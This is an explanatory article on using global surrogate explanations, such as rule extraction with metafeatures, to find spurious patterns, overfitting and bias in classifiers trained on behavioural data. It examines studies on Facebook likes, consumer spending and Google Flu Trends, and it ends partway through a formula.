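# Using global explanations to find spurious patterns, overfitting and social bias in models trained on behavioural data

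## What is a global explanation, and what does accuracy leave out?

A global explanation is a short, readable summary of how a machine-learning model behaves over all cases. People usually want one when the model is a classifier, which sorts cases into classes such as "will repay" and "will default", and when nobody can follow its working directly. Companies and public bodies train many such classifiers on behavioural data, which records many small actions by many people, such as purchases, page likes, film views and searches. They use these classifiers to detect fraud, score credit applicants, target advertisements and study voters.

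To build a classifier, a developer collects past cases. Each case has features, the facts the model receives, and a label, the class the developer takes to be correct. The developer keeps some cases out of training and later tests the model on them. The share of these cases where the model's answer matches the label is the held-out accuracy, the usual measure of how good a model is. The case for global explanations depends on the claim that a model can do well on this measure and still have serious faults.

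### Behavioural data and black-box models

Behavioural data usually form a very large table in which almost every cell is zero. For *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) collected the Facebook likes of 58,466 American volunteers. Their table has a row for each person and a column for each of 55,814 pages, with a 1 where the person liked the page and a 0 everywhere else. Volunteers liked 170 pages on average (the median was 68), so only about 0.3% of the roughly 3.3 billion cells hold a 1. *The Impact of Cloaking Digital Footprints on User Privacy and Personalization* (Goethals, Matz and colleagues, 2023) reports that in a larger table from the same project, about 99.9% of cells are zero and no page is liked by a majority of users.

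These thin rows still carry a lot of information. Kosinski and colleagues compressed the columns into 100 combinations of pages and fitted simple regression models to them. The models correctly identified which person was which in 93% of random pairs of one man and one woman, and in 95% of random pairs of one African American and one white American.

The models behind such results can be very simple. Chen, Fraiberger and colleagues (2015), in *Enhancing Transparency and Control when Drawing Data-Driven Inferences about Individuals*, rebuilt them and converted them back into weights on the individual pages. A person's score is then a plain sum:

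score = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β_J x_J

Here x_j is 1 if the person liked page j and 0 if not, β_j is the weight of that page, and J is the number of pages. Anyone can check the addition, but with tens of thousands of pages, a reader who worked through all the weights would still not know what sort of person the model puts in which class. For this reason Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2021), in *Metafeatures-based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data*, count any classifier that uses many features as a black-box model, whatever its mathematical form. Earlier authors had mostly used the term only for highly nonlinear models, such as neural networks.

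Ramon and colleagues argue that keeping only the fifty best pages would reduce accuracy. They cite, among other work, a benchmark of 41 behavioural data sets in which many features contributed to the predictions. If they are right, the difficulty comes from the data as much as from the choice of model.

Another shortcut is to keep the whole model but list only the pages most strongly tied to each class. Kosinski and colleagues published such lists. Their best predictors of high intelligence included "Thunderstorms", "The Colbert Report", "Science" and "Curly Fries". The researchers saw no obvious connection between curly fries and intelligence, and the University of Cambridge described the link as "seemingly incongruous or random".

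The list's low coverage is a bigger problem than its oddity. The coverage of a feature or rule is the share of cases to which it applies. Ramon and colleagues point out that when people like 170 pages out of 55,814, "Curly Fries" and its neighbours apply to only a small fraction of the users whom the model classes as highly intelligent. The model classified the rest using other pages. Coverage was also low for sexual orientation. Fewer than 5% of the users whom Kosinski and colleagues labelled gay had liked an explicitly gay page, so the predictions relied on weaker but more popular clues, such as "Britney Spears". An explanation based on the explicit pages would make sense but would apply to fewer than 5% of these users.

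### Global and local explanations

A local explanation accounts for one classification of one case. Chen and colleagues use a kind they call the evidence counterfactual, which is the smallest set of a person's likes that would have to be removed to stop the model from drawing its inference about that person. With a linear model, one can easily find this set by subtracting the weights of the pages the person liked from their score, largest first, until the score drops below the cutoff for a positive classification. Chen and colleagues set the cutoff so that the top 10% of users counted as positive, and found that people with hundreds of likes needed to hide only about seven on average.

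A local explanation can tell someone why a certain advertisement keeps appearing, but it describes the model poorly. In the data of Goethals and colleagues, a user had to hide six likes on average to avoid being classified as a Republican. Yet for more than 80% of the people the model would target as Republicans, hiding individual likes worked only temporarily, and the model would target them again after they had liked more pages. Many combinations of likes led to the same classification, and the local explanation had identified only one of them.

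A global explanation has to describe, at least roughly, how a model makes all its predictions. The most common way to get one is to train a surrogate, a simple model trained to reproduce the black-box model's outputs. If the surrogate consists of a few if-then rules, the procedure is called rule extraction. A rule about liking a single page would apply to very few people, so Ramon and colleagues write their rules in terms of metafeatures, which are groups of related fine-grained features treated as one, such as all likes of pages about machine learning.

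The quality of a surrogate depends first on its fidelity, the share of cases in which it predicts the same class as the black-box model. Fidelity measures agreement with the model, not with the truth, which suits someone looking for faults because a good surrogate of a faulty model will have the same faults. Quality also depends on stability, the extent to which the features in the explanation stay the same when the procedure is repeated on resampled training data.

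Both fidelity and accuracy are misleadingly high when one class is rare. Ramon and colleagues trained a classifier to pick out news posts about atheism, which made up 4.24% of their collection. Its accuracy was 96.6%, but a program that answered "no" to every post would reach 95.8%. The classifier found only about 60% of the atheism posts, and only about 60% of the posts it flagged were about atheism. A surrogate that always answered "no" would also agree with this classifier on almost every post. Ramon and colleagues therefore also define f-fidelity, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the surrogate's positive classifications that match the black-box model's) and recall (the share of the black-box model's positive classifications that the surrogate reproduces). A surrogate that always answers "no" has a recall of zero, so its f-fidelity is also zero.

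### What held-out accuracy can and cannot show

Held-out accuracy is better at revealing overfitting than other faults. A model overfits when it learns accidents of its training sample. This could easily happen with the intelligence data. Kosinski and colleagues had test scores for only 1,350 people, and a page would have about four fans among them on average. With 55,814 pages, some are bound to have four unusually clever fans by luck. A model that gave weight to those pages would do well in training and badly on anyone new, which a test on new people would reveal.

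Kosinski and colleagues tested on new people by splitting the volunteers into ten parts, training on nine, testing on the tenth and rotating. The correlation of 0.39 between predicted and measured intelligence comes from that procedure, so overfitting does not explain it. Some pages on the published list may still be unsound, because a model can predict fairly well overall even if some of its weights reflect chance patterns in the training data. Held-out accuracy also becomes unreliable if a developer tries hundreds of versions and keeps the one that scores best on the same test cases.

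A spurious pattern is a link between a feature and the label that holds in the collected data but is irrelevant to the task or will not last. Held-out accuracy does not reveal such a pattern, because the test cases come from the same source as the training cases and contain the same link. Suppose a shop wants to predict who will buy running shoes, and for the moment viewers of a certain television series buy them while other people do not. This cue agrees with the label in 90% of the records, so a model that uses only the cue is right on 900 of 1,000 test records. A year later the series is over, the cue agrees with the label in 60% of records, and the same model is right on 600 of 1,000. If the shop had also had a model that ignored the series and was right 80% of the time in both years, the original test would have led the shop to pick the model that did worse a year later.

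Other tests would have done better. Records from the following year would reveal the drop, but the shop would have to wait a year for them. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in the group of cases where the model does worst, would reveal the problem immediately, because the model's accuracy is zero on records where the cue and the label disagree. But the shop could form that group only if it already suspected the cue.

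A global explanation might raise the suspicion. For this model it would be one line long (if the person watched the series, predict a purchase), and a manager who read it would probably be uneasy. But the unease would come from what the manager knows about television and shoes, because nothing in the rule shows that it is temporary. Strangeness is not a reliable sign either. "Curly Fries" looks absurd as a mark of intelligence, but the link could have been a passing fashion, a coincidence among 1,350 people or a lasting difference in taste.

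An explanation should also show which features the model relies on. A model relies on a feature if changing that feature changes the model's output; a correlation between the two is not enough. If viewers of the series are mostly young, a surrogate with a rule about age may match the shoe model's output quite well, even though the shoe model has never received anyone's age.

Accuracy is a poor guide to how a model relies on a person's data. Chen and colleagues compared their logistic regression with naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats overlapping likes as if each were independent evidence. Predictive performance differed by only 5% on average, excluding the prediction of sex, but the number of likes that a user had to hide to escape an inference rose from about seven with logistic regression to 57 with naive Bayes.

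Social bias is a model's tendency to treat members of some social group worse without good reason, often because the training data record past unfairness. It commonly involves a protected attribute, a characteristic such as sex or race that the law limits as a basis for treating people differently. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, for example, forbids creditors to discriminate and requires them to give reasons when they refuse a loan.

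Held-out accuracy misses bias in the labels, because the test labels come from the same source as the training labels. If loan officers used to turn down sound applicants from one neighbourhood and the labels record those decisions, a model that turns down the same people is marked correct. Even where nobody has been unfair, a label may not measure what its name suggests. Kosinski and colleagues took ethnic origin from a visual inspection of profile pictures and sexual orientation from the "Interested in" field on Facebook. Their 95% for ethnicity therefore measures agreement with someone's impression of a photograph. Similarly, a test on clicks measures how well a model predicts clicks, including those that people regret.

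If the labels are trustworthy, a developer can learn something by computing accuracy separately for each group. Deleting the protected attribute is not enough to prevent bias, because other columns may be proxies, which are permitted features that carry information about it. In the Kosinski data, fans of "Hello Kitty" were more likely than other users to be African American, and thousands of such columns together allowed the near-perfect separation of groups reported above.

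### The proposal and its source

Ramon and colleagues write that models trained on big data "may learn incorrect trends, overfit the data or perpetuate ...", and that global interpretability allows people to verify what a model has learned. Someone who knows the business can read a page of rules describing the model, notice one that makes no sense or seems discriminatory, and send the model back for correction. Evidence is needed that the rules match the model closely, that the fault is large enough to appear in them, and that the reader will recognise it, because the method fails if any of these is untrue.

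For the sentence about faults, Ramon and colleagues cite the journal version of the paper by Chen and colleagues, *Enhancing Transparency and Control When Drawing Data-Driven Inferences About Individuals*, published in *Big Data* in 2017. It is an odd source, because its abstract is about the control users have over inferences about them and mentions neither overfitting nor social bias. The 2015 working paper comes closest to the claim when it warns that inferences may be wrong "due to a lack of data or inadequate models". A 2016 workshop paper with the same title, by Chen, Fraiberger and colleagues, adds that some errors simply reflect the probabilistic nature of inference. Lack of data is a cause of overfitting, and "inadequate models" could be stretched to cover spurious patterns, but neither phrase is a claim about social bias.

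The explanations in these papers are also local. Their one result about mistakes is that false inferences were easier to undo than true ones. In the workshop paper, users had to hide 5.6 likes on average to undo a wrong classification and 9.9 to undo a correct one. For the inference that someone is Muslim, the figures were about 3 and 28. So a wrong classification often depends on a few pages, which is useful for the person concerned to know. But neither paper uses a summary of a whole model to search for a fault, so Ramon and colleagues' proposal needs evidence from elsewhere.

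## How can a model with thousands of features be summarised in a few rules?

### Rule extraction step by step

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) describes TREPAN, an early algorithm for building a readable surrogate. TREPAN runs selected inputs through a trained neural network and builds a decision tree from the outputs.

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests on features. A case enters at the top, follows one branch at each test and ends in a leaf, which carries a class. The basic recipe has four steps:

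1. Train the model on past cases and their true labels.
2. Run the cases through the trained model and record the class it predicts for each.
3. Fit a small decision tree to the same cases, using the recorded predictions in place of the true labels.
4. Read off the rules. Each path from the top of the tree to a leaf is one rule, and the tests along the path are its conditions.

*ReasonX* (2026), a paper on software for querying explanations, implements the first three steps in five lines of Python. Its example limits the tree to depth three, so no path has more than three tests. Each extra level can double the number of leaves, so a tree of depth d gives at most 2^d rules, which is eight at depth three and 32 at depth five.

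The third step matters most, because it makes the tree describe the model instead of the data. *Gaining insight into AI systems on digital footprints* (Ramon, 2021) illustrates the difference with four cases. Their true labels are 1, 1, 0, 1, the model predicts 1, 0, 1, 1, and the rules predict 1, 0, 1, 0. The model is right in two cases, so its accuracy is 50%. The rules match the model in three cases, so their fidelity is 75%, even though they match the true label in only one. Because the tree is meant to describe the model, any disagreement between the two is a defect of the rules, not the model, as *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) points out.

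Ramon and colleagues fitted their trees with CART, a standard algorithm that compares the possible tests at each step and keeps the one that leaves the two most uniform groups. CART measures how mixed a group is with the Gini index. If a share p of the group is positive,

Gini = 2p(1 − p)

The Gini index is 0 when everyone in the group has the same class and reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the two classes are equally common. The best test gives the two new groups the lowest average Gini index, weighted by their size.

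### Why single pages make poor rules

Suppose a model puts 300 of 1,000 users in the positive class. Ten users like a certain page, and all ten are in that class. The Gini index for all 1,000 users is 0.42. Splitting them by whether they like the page gives a group of ten with an index of 0 and a group of 990 with an index of 0.414. The weighted average only falls to 0.41, even though liking the page perfectly predicts the positive class for those ten users.

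Adding more pages does not help much. In a tree of depth five, a user who likes none of the tested pages takes the "no" branch at all five tests. If each of those pages has ten fans, at least 950 users end up in the same leaf and receive the same class. Such a tree can match the model on at most 750 users, compared with 700 for a tree that puts everyone in the negative class.

Real pages can be more popular than this. In Ramon's slides, the 100 top features of a logistic regression (a model that turns a weighted sum of features into a probability) have an average coverage of 5.52%. A tree that splits on five pages with that coverage would still leave at least 72% of users in one leaf.

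Moeyersoms, d'Alessandro and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining Classification Models Built on High-Dimensional Sparse Data*, measured the same problem in a model that selected people to see a luxury retailer's advertisements. Its features were several million web addresses that people might have visited. The researchers kept only the top-ranked addresses, set all the others to zero and counted how many users the model still classified as positive. When they ranked addresses by weight alone, the count was only about half as high as when they also considered how often people visited each address.

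Text causes similar trouble, because most words are absent from most documents. Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans (2018), in *Rule induction for global explanation of trained models*, extracted rules from a neural network that sorted news posts into medicine, space, electronics and cryptography. They built the rules from the 1,000 most important of the network's 30,346 word features. Averaged over the four classes, the rules usually matched the network's classification when they applied (precision 0.95), but they missed many of its classifications (recall 0.69). One rule for electronics had nine conditions, eight of which required a word to be absent, including "people", "key" and "medication". The reported scores are on the optimistic side, because results varied a good deal with the settings and the random seed, and Sushil and colleagues reported the best run.

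Rules about single items can also be hard to interpret. *Can metafeatures help improve explanations of prediction models* (Ramon, Martens and colleagues, 2021), the journal version of the metafeature paper, includes a rule from a model that predicts sex from Facebook likes. The rule classifies people as female if they like the magazine "Flair", Lou Reed, and Angus and Julia Stone. A reader can follow this rule but learns little from it about how the model classifies anyone else.

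### Grouping features into metafeatures

Ramon and colleagues leave the model unchanged and give metafeatures only to the tree. Training the model itself on these groups would be simpler, but *Explainable AI for Psychological Profiling from Digital Footprints* (2021), a study of personality predictions from spending data, notes that this generally makes predictions worse, as keeping only the best pages would.

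Experts can define the groups by hand, for instance by sorting films into genres. Where nobody has done so, Ramon and colleagues derive them from the data by matrix factorisation. They start with the table X, which has n rows for people and m columns for pages, and look for two smaller tables whose product comes close to it:

X ≈ LR

L has n rows and k columns, and R has k rows and m columns, where k is the number of groups. Each row of R shows how strongly each page belongs to one group. The main method, non-negative matrix factorisation, allows no negative numbers in L or R, which makes the groups easier to interpret.

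In an invented example with six users and six pages, a model predicts who will buy a cookbook. It gives "Pasta" a weight of 3, "Baking" and "Soup" a weight of 1 each, and the three technology pages a weight of −1 each. It predicts "yes" when a user's total is above zero.

| User | Pasta | Baking | Soup | Phones | Laptops | Consoles | Score | Model's class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | yes |
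| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | yes |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | yes |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 | no |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 | no |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −2 | no |

With k = 2, the best factorisation is

L = (1, 0) for users 1 to 3 and (0, 1) for users 4 to 6

R = (⅔, ⅔, ⅔, 0, 0, 0) in the first row and (0, 0, 0, ⅔, ⅔, ⅔) in the second

The product LR has the value ⅔ in every cooking cell for users 1 to 3, including the "Soup" cell of user 1, who never liked that page. The factorisation has replaced individual likes with a general interest in cooking.

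Next, Ramon and colleagues assign each page to the one group where its value in R is largest. "Pasta", "Baking" and "Soup" form the first metafeature and the technology pages form the second. For each user, they then divide the number of likes in each group by the user's total number of likes. User 1 has two likes, both for cooking pages, so the shares are 100% and 0%. The tree uses these shares instead of the numbers in L because a condition such as "more than 30% of likes are for cooking pages" is easy to understand, while "metafeature 1 above 0.3" would have no obvious meaning.

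Finally, CART fits a tree to these shares to predict the model's classes. The tree needs only one test to classify all six users as the model does. It predicts "yes" if more than half of a user's likes are for cooking pages. A tree that uses single pages needs two tests, for example "Baking" and then "Soup".

New users show how the two trees differ. A seventh user likes only "Pasta". The model's score is 3, so it predicts "yes". The metafeature tree also predicts "yes", but the page tree predicts "no" because this user likes neither "Baking" nor "Soup". An eighth user likes "Pasta", "Phones" and "Laptops". The score is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, so the model again predicts "yes", but the metafeature tree predicts "no" because only a third of the likes are for cooking pages. The metafeature counts all three cooking pages equally, although the model gives them different weights. Metafeatures gain coverage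 but lose this kind of detail, and it is an open question whether that trade-off is worthwhile in real data.

In the real experiments, Ramon and colleagues tried values of k from 10 to 1,000 and kept the one with the highest fidelity on cases set aside for this purpose. They limited trees to depth five, which allows at most 32 rules with at most five conditions each. They based this limit on research suggesting that people prefer simple decision rules, not on a test with readers.

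### Formulas for fidelity, f-fidelity and stability

For N test cases, let ŷᵢ be the class that the model gives to case i, and let rᵢ be the class that the rules give to it. Then

fidelity = (number of cases where rᵢ = ŷᵢ) / N

If P is the rules' precision and R their recall in reproducing the model's positive classifications, then

f-fidelity = 2PR / (P + R)

To measure stability, Ramon and colleagues draw B = 10 bootstrap samples, which are random samples of the training data drawn with replacement. They extract rules from each sample and list the features that appear in them. For two lists F_v and F_w, the overlap is the Jaccard coefficient, the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one:

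J(F_v, F_w) = |F_v ∩ F_w| / |F_v ∪ F_w|

Stability is the average of J over all pairs of samples. When B = 10, there are 45 pairs. If two trees use ten features each and share three, J is 3/17, or about 18%.

The cookbook example shows why this number can be low. All six pages reduce the Gini index by the same amount in the first test, so a tiny change in the data determines which page CART picks. One sample might give a tree with "Baking" and "Soup", and another might give a tree with "Laptops" and "Phones". Both trees match the model on all six users, but their overlap is zero.

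Metafeatures are also difficult to match across samples, because the factorisation groups features differently in each one. Ramon and colleagues treat two metafeatures as the same if their lists of 20 top-weighted features have a Jaccard coefficient above 0.5.

### The test on nine data sets

Ramon and colleagues compared rules on the original features with rules on metafeatures for nine data sets, seven behavioural and two textual. The model was a logistic regression in every case. The table gives fidelity and stability in percent, along with the approximate fidelity of a single rule that always predicts the model's more common class.

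| Data set and target | Groups (k) | Fidelity of one constant rule | Fidelity, original features | Fidelity, metafeatures | Stability, original features | Stability, metafeatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 100K, sex | 100 | 71.1 | 72.4 | 75.3 | 5.9 | 5.5 |
| MovieLens 1M, sex | 10 | 71.7 | 75.5 | 78.9 | 8.5 | 75.2 |
| Airline tweets, sentiment | 700 | 83.9 | 90.5 | 90.8 | 33.1 | 17.7 |
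| Facebook likes, sex | 70 | 67.6 | 75.1 | 81.7 | 11.7 | 18.8 |
| Yahoo Movies, sex | 100 | 71.1 | 77.3 | 80.4 | 22.6 | 18.9 |
| Ta-Feng supermarket purchases, age | 10 | 54.8 | 68.7 | 69.4 | 20.4 | 76.6 |
| 20 Newsgroups, atheism | 70 | 95.8 | 96.4 | 96.1 | 26.5 | 15.8 |
| Libimseti profile ratings, sex | 10 | 55.5 | 77.2 | 94.5 | 24.3 | 65.4 |
| Flickr pictures, popularity | 30 | 63.1 | 63.2 | 83.7 | 38.4 | 38.7 |

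Metafeatures gave higher fidelity on eight data sets and lower fidelity on one, with a mean gain of 6.05 percentage points. The difference is statistically significant at the 1% level. F-fidelity rose by 16.47 points on average, and was also higher on eight data sets and lower on one. In the journal version, Ramon and colleagues repeated the comparison with random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. Metafeatures did better on all nine data sets, with a mean gain of 5.84 points.

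The gains vary widely around the mean. Flickr and Libimseti account for about 70% of the total gain for logistic regression, and the other seven data sets average 2.4 points. The gain is less than one point on the airline tweets and the supermarket purchases.

Flickr is the clearest success for metafeatures. With the original features, fidelity was 63.23%, barely above the 63.09% from always predicting that a picture is unpopular, and f-fidelity was 0.84%, so the rules reproduced almost none of the model's positive classifications. With metafeatures, fidelity rose to 83.69% and f-fidelity to 78.09%. Flickr's features are the sparsest of the nine data sets, so the result fits the argument about coverage. Ramon and colleagues also compared the most informative metafeature in each data set with the most informative original feature. Fidelity tended to rise more when the metafeature had a larger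 advantage in reducing the Gini index. The correlation was strong, at 0.81, though based on only nine data sets.

For the Facebook likes of 6,733 people in Flanders, fidelity rose from 75.08% to 81.73%, so the metafeature rules still disagree with the model about roughly one person in five or six. They are also less accurate, classifying 79.65% of people correctly compared with the model's 85.22%. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found a similar loss in surrogates for neural networks that predict numbers instead of classes. Surrogates could match a network closely and still lack its advantage over simpler models, and several did worse than linear models trained directly on the data. A high fidelity score can come largely from easy cases that almost any model would classify the same way.

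Groups defined by experts, which were available for only two of the data sets, did not do as well as groups derived from the data. For Facebook, 50 hand-made categories gave a fidelity of 77.66%, better than single pages but worse than the derived groups. For MovieLens 1M, 18 film genres gave 71.47%, slightly less than the constant rule. Genres are easy to understand, but they evidently do not divide films the way this model does.

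### Two instructive exceptions

Metafeatures lowered fidelity on only one data set, 20 Newsgroups, the source of the atheism posts discussed earlier. The model flags so few posts that a rule that always predicts "no" matches its predictions for about 95.8% of posts. Rules based on single words had a fidelity of 96.38% and an f-fidelity of 32.68%, compared with 96.11% and 27.67% for rules based on metafeatures.

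In 1,000 posts, the model flags about 42. The published averages imply that the word rules flag about 11, of which about nine are among the model's 42. The rules therefore miss about 33 of the posts the model flags, and these are the posts someone checking an atheism classifier would want explained. Ramon and colleagues acknowledge that they could have chosen the tree depth and the number of groups by f-fidelity instead.

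Another remedy is to subtract the agreement that would arise by chance. Cohen's kappa does this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) includes a kappa of at least 0.8 among its four criteria for a faithful surrogate. The averages published by Ramon and colleagues imply a kappa of about 0.3 for the newsgroup rules. By the same calculation, the metafeature rules would reach 0.8 on only one of the nine data sets, Libimseti.

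For the Libimseti data, however, a surrogate was unnecessary. The data record which profiles users of a Czech social network rated, and the model predicts each user's sex from those ratings. The full logistic regression was right for 82.71% of users, while a small tree on the original features, fitted to copy that model, was right for 94.38%. Ramon and colleagues explain that a few profiles have both high coverage and high predictive power, so a few tests are enough. They advise checking whether a small model performs as well as the large one before extracting any rules. If it does, a developer can use the small model and read it directly.

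The metafeature rules for Libimseti matched the model far better than the rules on single profiles did (94.52% against 77.18%), but they were less accurate (87.94%). This is expected, because a closer copy repeats more of the model's mistakes.

These figures need caution. Both versions of the paper print an accuracy of 99.63% for Libimseti rules built with another factorisation method, which cannot be right. Those rules have a fidelity of 93.12%, so they differ from the model on 6.88% of users. The model's accuracy is 82.71%, so even if the rules were right every time they differed from it, their accuracy could not exceed 82.71 + 6.88 = 89.59%. The 94.38% is possible, but only if a tree trained to copy the model corrected more than 99% of the model's mistakes. The advice to try a small model first is still sound, because the mean gain in fidelity without Libimseti is 4.64 points and remains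 significant at the 5% level.

### The trade-off between fidelity and stability

Metafeatures did not reliably make explanations more stable. Stability rose on five data sets and fell on four, and the difference was not significant. The number of groups seems to explain much of the variation. Stability was between 65% and 77% on the three data sets where ten groups gave the best fidelity, and between 5% and 39% on the other six, which used 30 to 700 groups. Trees from different samples are likely to use many of the same groups when there are only ten. When there are 700, many are nearly equivalent, so trees can rely on different ones, and the groups also change from sample to sample.

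For most data sets, by contrast, fidelity first rises as the number of groups increases, because narrower groups preserve more of what distinguishes one page from another. Beyond some point it falls, because the tree begins to fit noise in the training sample. The number of groups that gives the best fidelity can therefore give poor stability.

On the Facebook data, explanations using 70 groups from the main method had a fidelity of 81.73% and a stability of 18.81%. With ten groups from singular value decomposition, a factorisation that permits negative numbers, fidelity was 78.30% and stability 65.32%. Fidelity was thus 3.4 points lower and stability more than 46 points higher, although some of the gain in stability may be due to the change of method. The second explanation may well be better for finding faults in the model, because if a suspicious group appears in the rules from one sample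 but not the next, its absence from any single explanation is weak evidence that the model ignores it. Ramon and colleagues leave open what to do when several rule sets match the model about equally well.

Allowing more rules can also raise fidelity, but it makes the summary harder to read. When Ramon and colleagues let the Flickr tree on original features grow far beyond depth five, up to a limit of 200, its fidelity improved, but it became too large to read as a summary. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) describes the general aim as minimising a penalty for poor fidelity plus a penalty for complexity, with a weight λ that sets how much simplicity counts. No formula gives the right λ, because it depends on how much the reader can take in and how serious an error would be. The same paper recommends reporting the regions where a global surrogate is unreliable, because one simple model may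 hide differences in how the original model treats groups of cases.

More data can reduce instability. Because a surrogate learns from the model's predictions, a developer can generate artificial training cases and let the model label them. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, use statistical tests to decide how many of these cases each split needs so that repeating the procedure would very probably produce the same split. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) also generates artificial cases and offers a mathematical argument that the extracted trees become more stable as the number of cases increases. Ramon and colleagues did not try this with behavioural data and left more advanced extraction methods to later work. It might be harder with such data, because the artificial users would need realistic combinations of likes across thousands of pages.

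### What the study left untested

Ramon and colleagues assume that the metafeatures have a clear meaning. They did not test this with people, though they say that doing so would require such experiments. The assumption is doubtful for groups derived from data, because the factorisation produces only lists of weighted features, which the researchers have to name. One Facebook rule classifies people as female if less than 2% of their likes are for "Female media", less than 6% for "Cooking" and more than 11% for "Interior Design". The top 20 pages in "Cooking" include a zoo, a radio station, a job site and an online shop as well as food pages. In the MovieLens data, the group labelled "Crime" includes *The Untouchables* and *Seven*, but also *Titanic*, *Chariots of Fire* and *Little Buddha*. A manager who reads only the labels could approve or reject a rule for the wrong reason.

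The study also did not test whether the rules expose faults. The researchers noticed one problem in the newsgroup model while preparing their examples, but they did not plant any faults or count how many the rules revealed. The fidelity scores don't show this either, because rules that match a model on 82% of cases might miss a fault that affects 3% of cases, and an average over everyone can hide lower fidelity for one group.

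### Other forms of summary

Rules are only one way to summarise a model. A feature ranking is simpler, and Moeyersoms and colleagues built one by computing a local explanation for every user and adding up the results. In one such ranking for the luxury retailer's model, eBay came first although it was only seventeenth by weight, because so many people visit it. *φ-Table* (2025) presents feature contributions in a table that also reports fidelity and stability. An additive model can also serve as a surrogate, with a curve for each feature's effect. *Function Trees* (2024) extends this idea to combinations of features. Its summary of one random forest included several three-way combinations that were not in the function that generated the data, and a plot alone cannot show whether such patterns come from the model or the surrogate. *ExplainReduce* (2025) reduces many local explanations to a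 small set of simple models, each of which describes some of the cases. A developer could also ask a language model to describe a classifier in ordinary sentences. These would be easier to read than a tree, but to measure their fidelity, someone would have to use them to predict the classifier's output on new cases.

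## Can a summary show that a consumer-data model has learned a temporary or overfitted pattern?

### Predicting personality from spending

In *Explainable AI for Psychological Profiling from Digital Footprints*, Ramon, Farrokhnia, Matz and Martens extracted rules from models trained on consumer data and checked them for signs of weakness in the models. The data came from a US non-profit whose app helps people on low incomes to save. The dataset covered about 4.5 million transactions made in 2019 by 6,408 users who had linked their bank accounts to the app and filled in a personality questionnaire.

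Each transaction belonged to one of 285 categories, such as taxis or beauty products. For every user, the researchers computed each category's share of transactions and share of money, which gave 570 features. Eight general measures, such as the average amount per transaction, brought the total to 578. The models predicted the Big Five personality traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness) and 15 narrower facets. A user counted as high on a trait if their score was in roughly the top third.

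The researchers chose random forests, which did slightly better than linear models, but the predictions were weak. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who has the trait than to a randomly chosen person who does not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and the random forests' AUCs ranged from about 0.53 to 0.64.

To explain the models that predict high levels of the five traits, the researchers fitted trees of depth three and tested them on people left out of the training data. The table shows the results in percent. A random explanation makes as many positive classifications as the model but assigns them by chance. The fourth column, calculated from the published figures, shows the fidelity of always predicting "no".

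| Trait | Fidelity of the rules | Fidelity of a random explanation | Fidelity of always "no" | Share of the model's positives that the rules find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | 79.0 | 58.2 | 70.2 | 58.6 |
| Conscientiousness | 75.8 | 58.7 | 70.9 | 45.8 |
| Extraversion | 78.5 | 55.6 | 66.7 | 45.4 |
| Agreeableness | 81.6 | 61.0 | 73.4 | 59.8 |
| Openness | 72.1 | 56.8 | 68.4 | 45.7 |

The rules easily beat the random explanation, but they beat always answering "no" by only 4 to 12 points. They also miss 40% to 55% of the people whom the model classifies as high on a trait. The rules therefore describe only part of what each model does.

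The rules for conscientiousness are typical. The model tends to classify people as highly conscientious if more than 0.4% of their transactions are with Square Cash, an app for sending money to friends and family, and more than 0.3% are for beauty products. If they buy fewer beauty products, they need to spend more than 0.8% of their money on clothing and accessories. People who use Square Cash less can still qualify if they often buy from discount stores and in a category called "shops".

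### The warning about Square Cash

Square Cash appears in all five rule sets and in 13 of the 14 rules. The researchers suggested that such an app might begin as a niche product whose users have similar personalities. If it then spread to everyone else, using it would reveal less about a person and the model would become less accurate. This kind of change over time in the relationship between the features and the label is called concept drift.

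An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Of 1,000 people, 330 are highly conscientious. At first 200 people use the app, and 100 of them (50%) are highly conscientious. Later, half of the other 800 people join, regardless of personality. The model and everyone's personality stay the same, but the app now has 600 users, of whom 215 (36%) are highly conscientious, hardly more than the 33% among all 1,000 people.

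The count of 13 rules out of 14 overstates the evidence. The feature that a tree tests first is in all of that tree's rules, and in four of the five trees it must be Square Cash, because no other feature is in all of the tree's rules. So the count mostly reflects one test per tree. But these tests are very sensitive to a change in habits. The average user made 708 transactions in the year, so a third payment with Square Cash would put them over the 0.4% threshold.

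The researchers inferred the risk of drift but did not test it. All their data came from 2019, so their held-out users had the same habits as the users in the training data. A proper test would apply the 2019 models, with and without Square Cash, to the same features from a later year. As in the running-shoe example, the suspicion came from outside knowledge, in this case about payment apps. The researchers could have suspected drift without rules, since their ranking of important features overlapped considerably with the features in the rules.

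### How Google chose its flu searches

Google Flu Trends ran from 2008 to 2015, long enough to show what happens to such patterns over time. It used searches to estimate the percentage of US doctor visits that involved influenza-like illness, one to two weeks before the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published its figures. Although it estimated a number rather than predicting a class, the risk of learning a temporary pattern is the same.

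*Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* (Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2009) describes how the developers selected the searches. They took the 50 million most common searches in the United States and measured how well each one, on its own, matched the CDC figures in nine regions. They then added searches to the model in order of this match, best first. Estimates for held-out weeks were best with 45 searches and became sharply worse after the developers added the 81st, "oscar nominations".

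The final model was

logit(P) = β₀ + β₁ logit(Q) + ε

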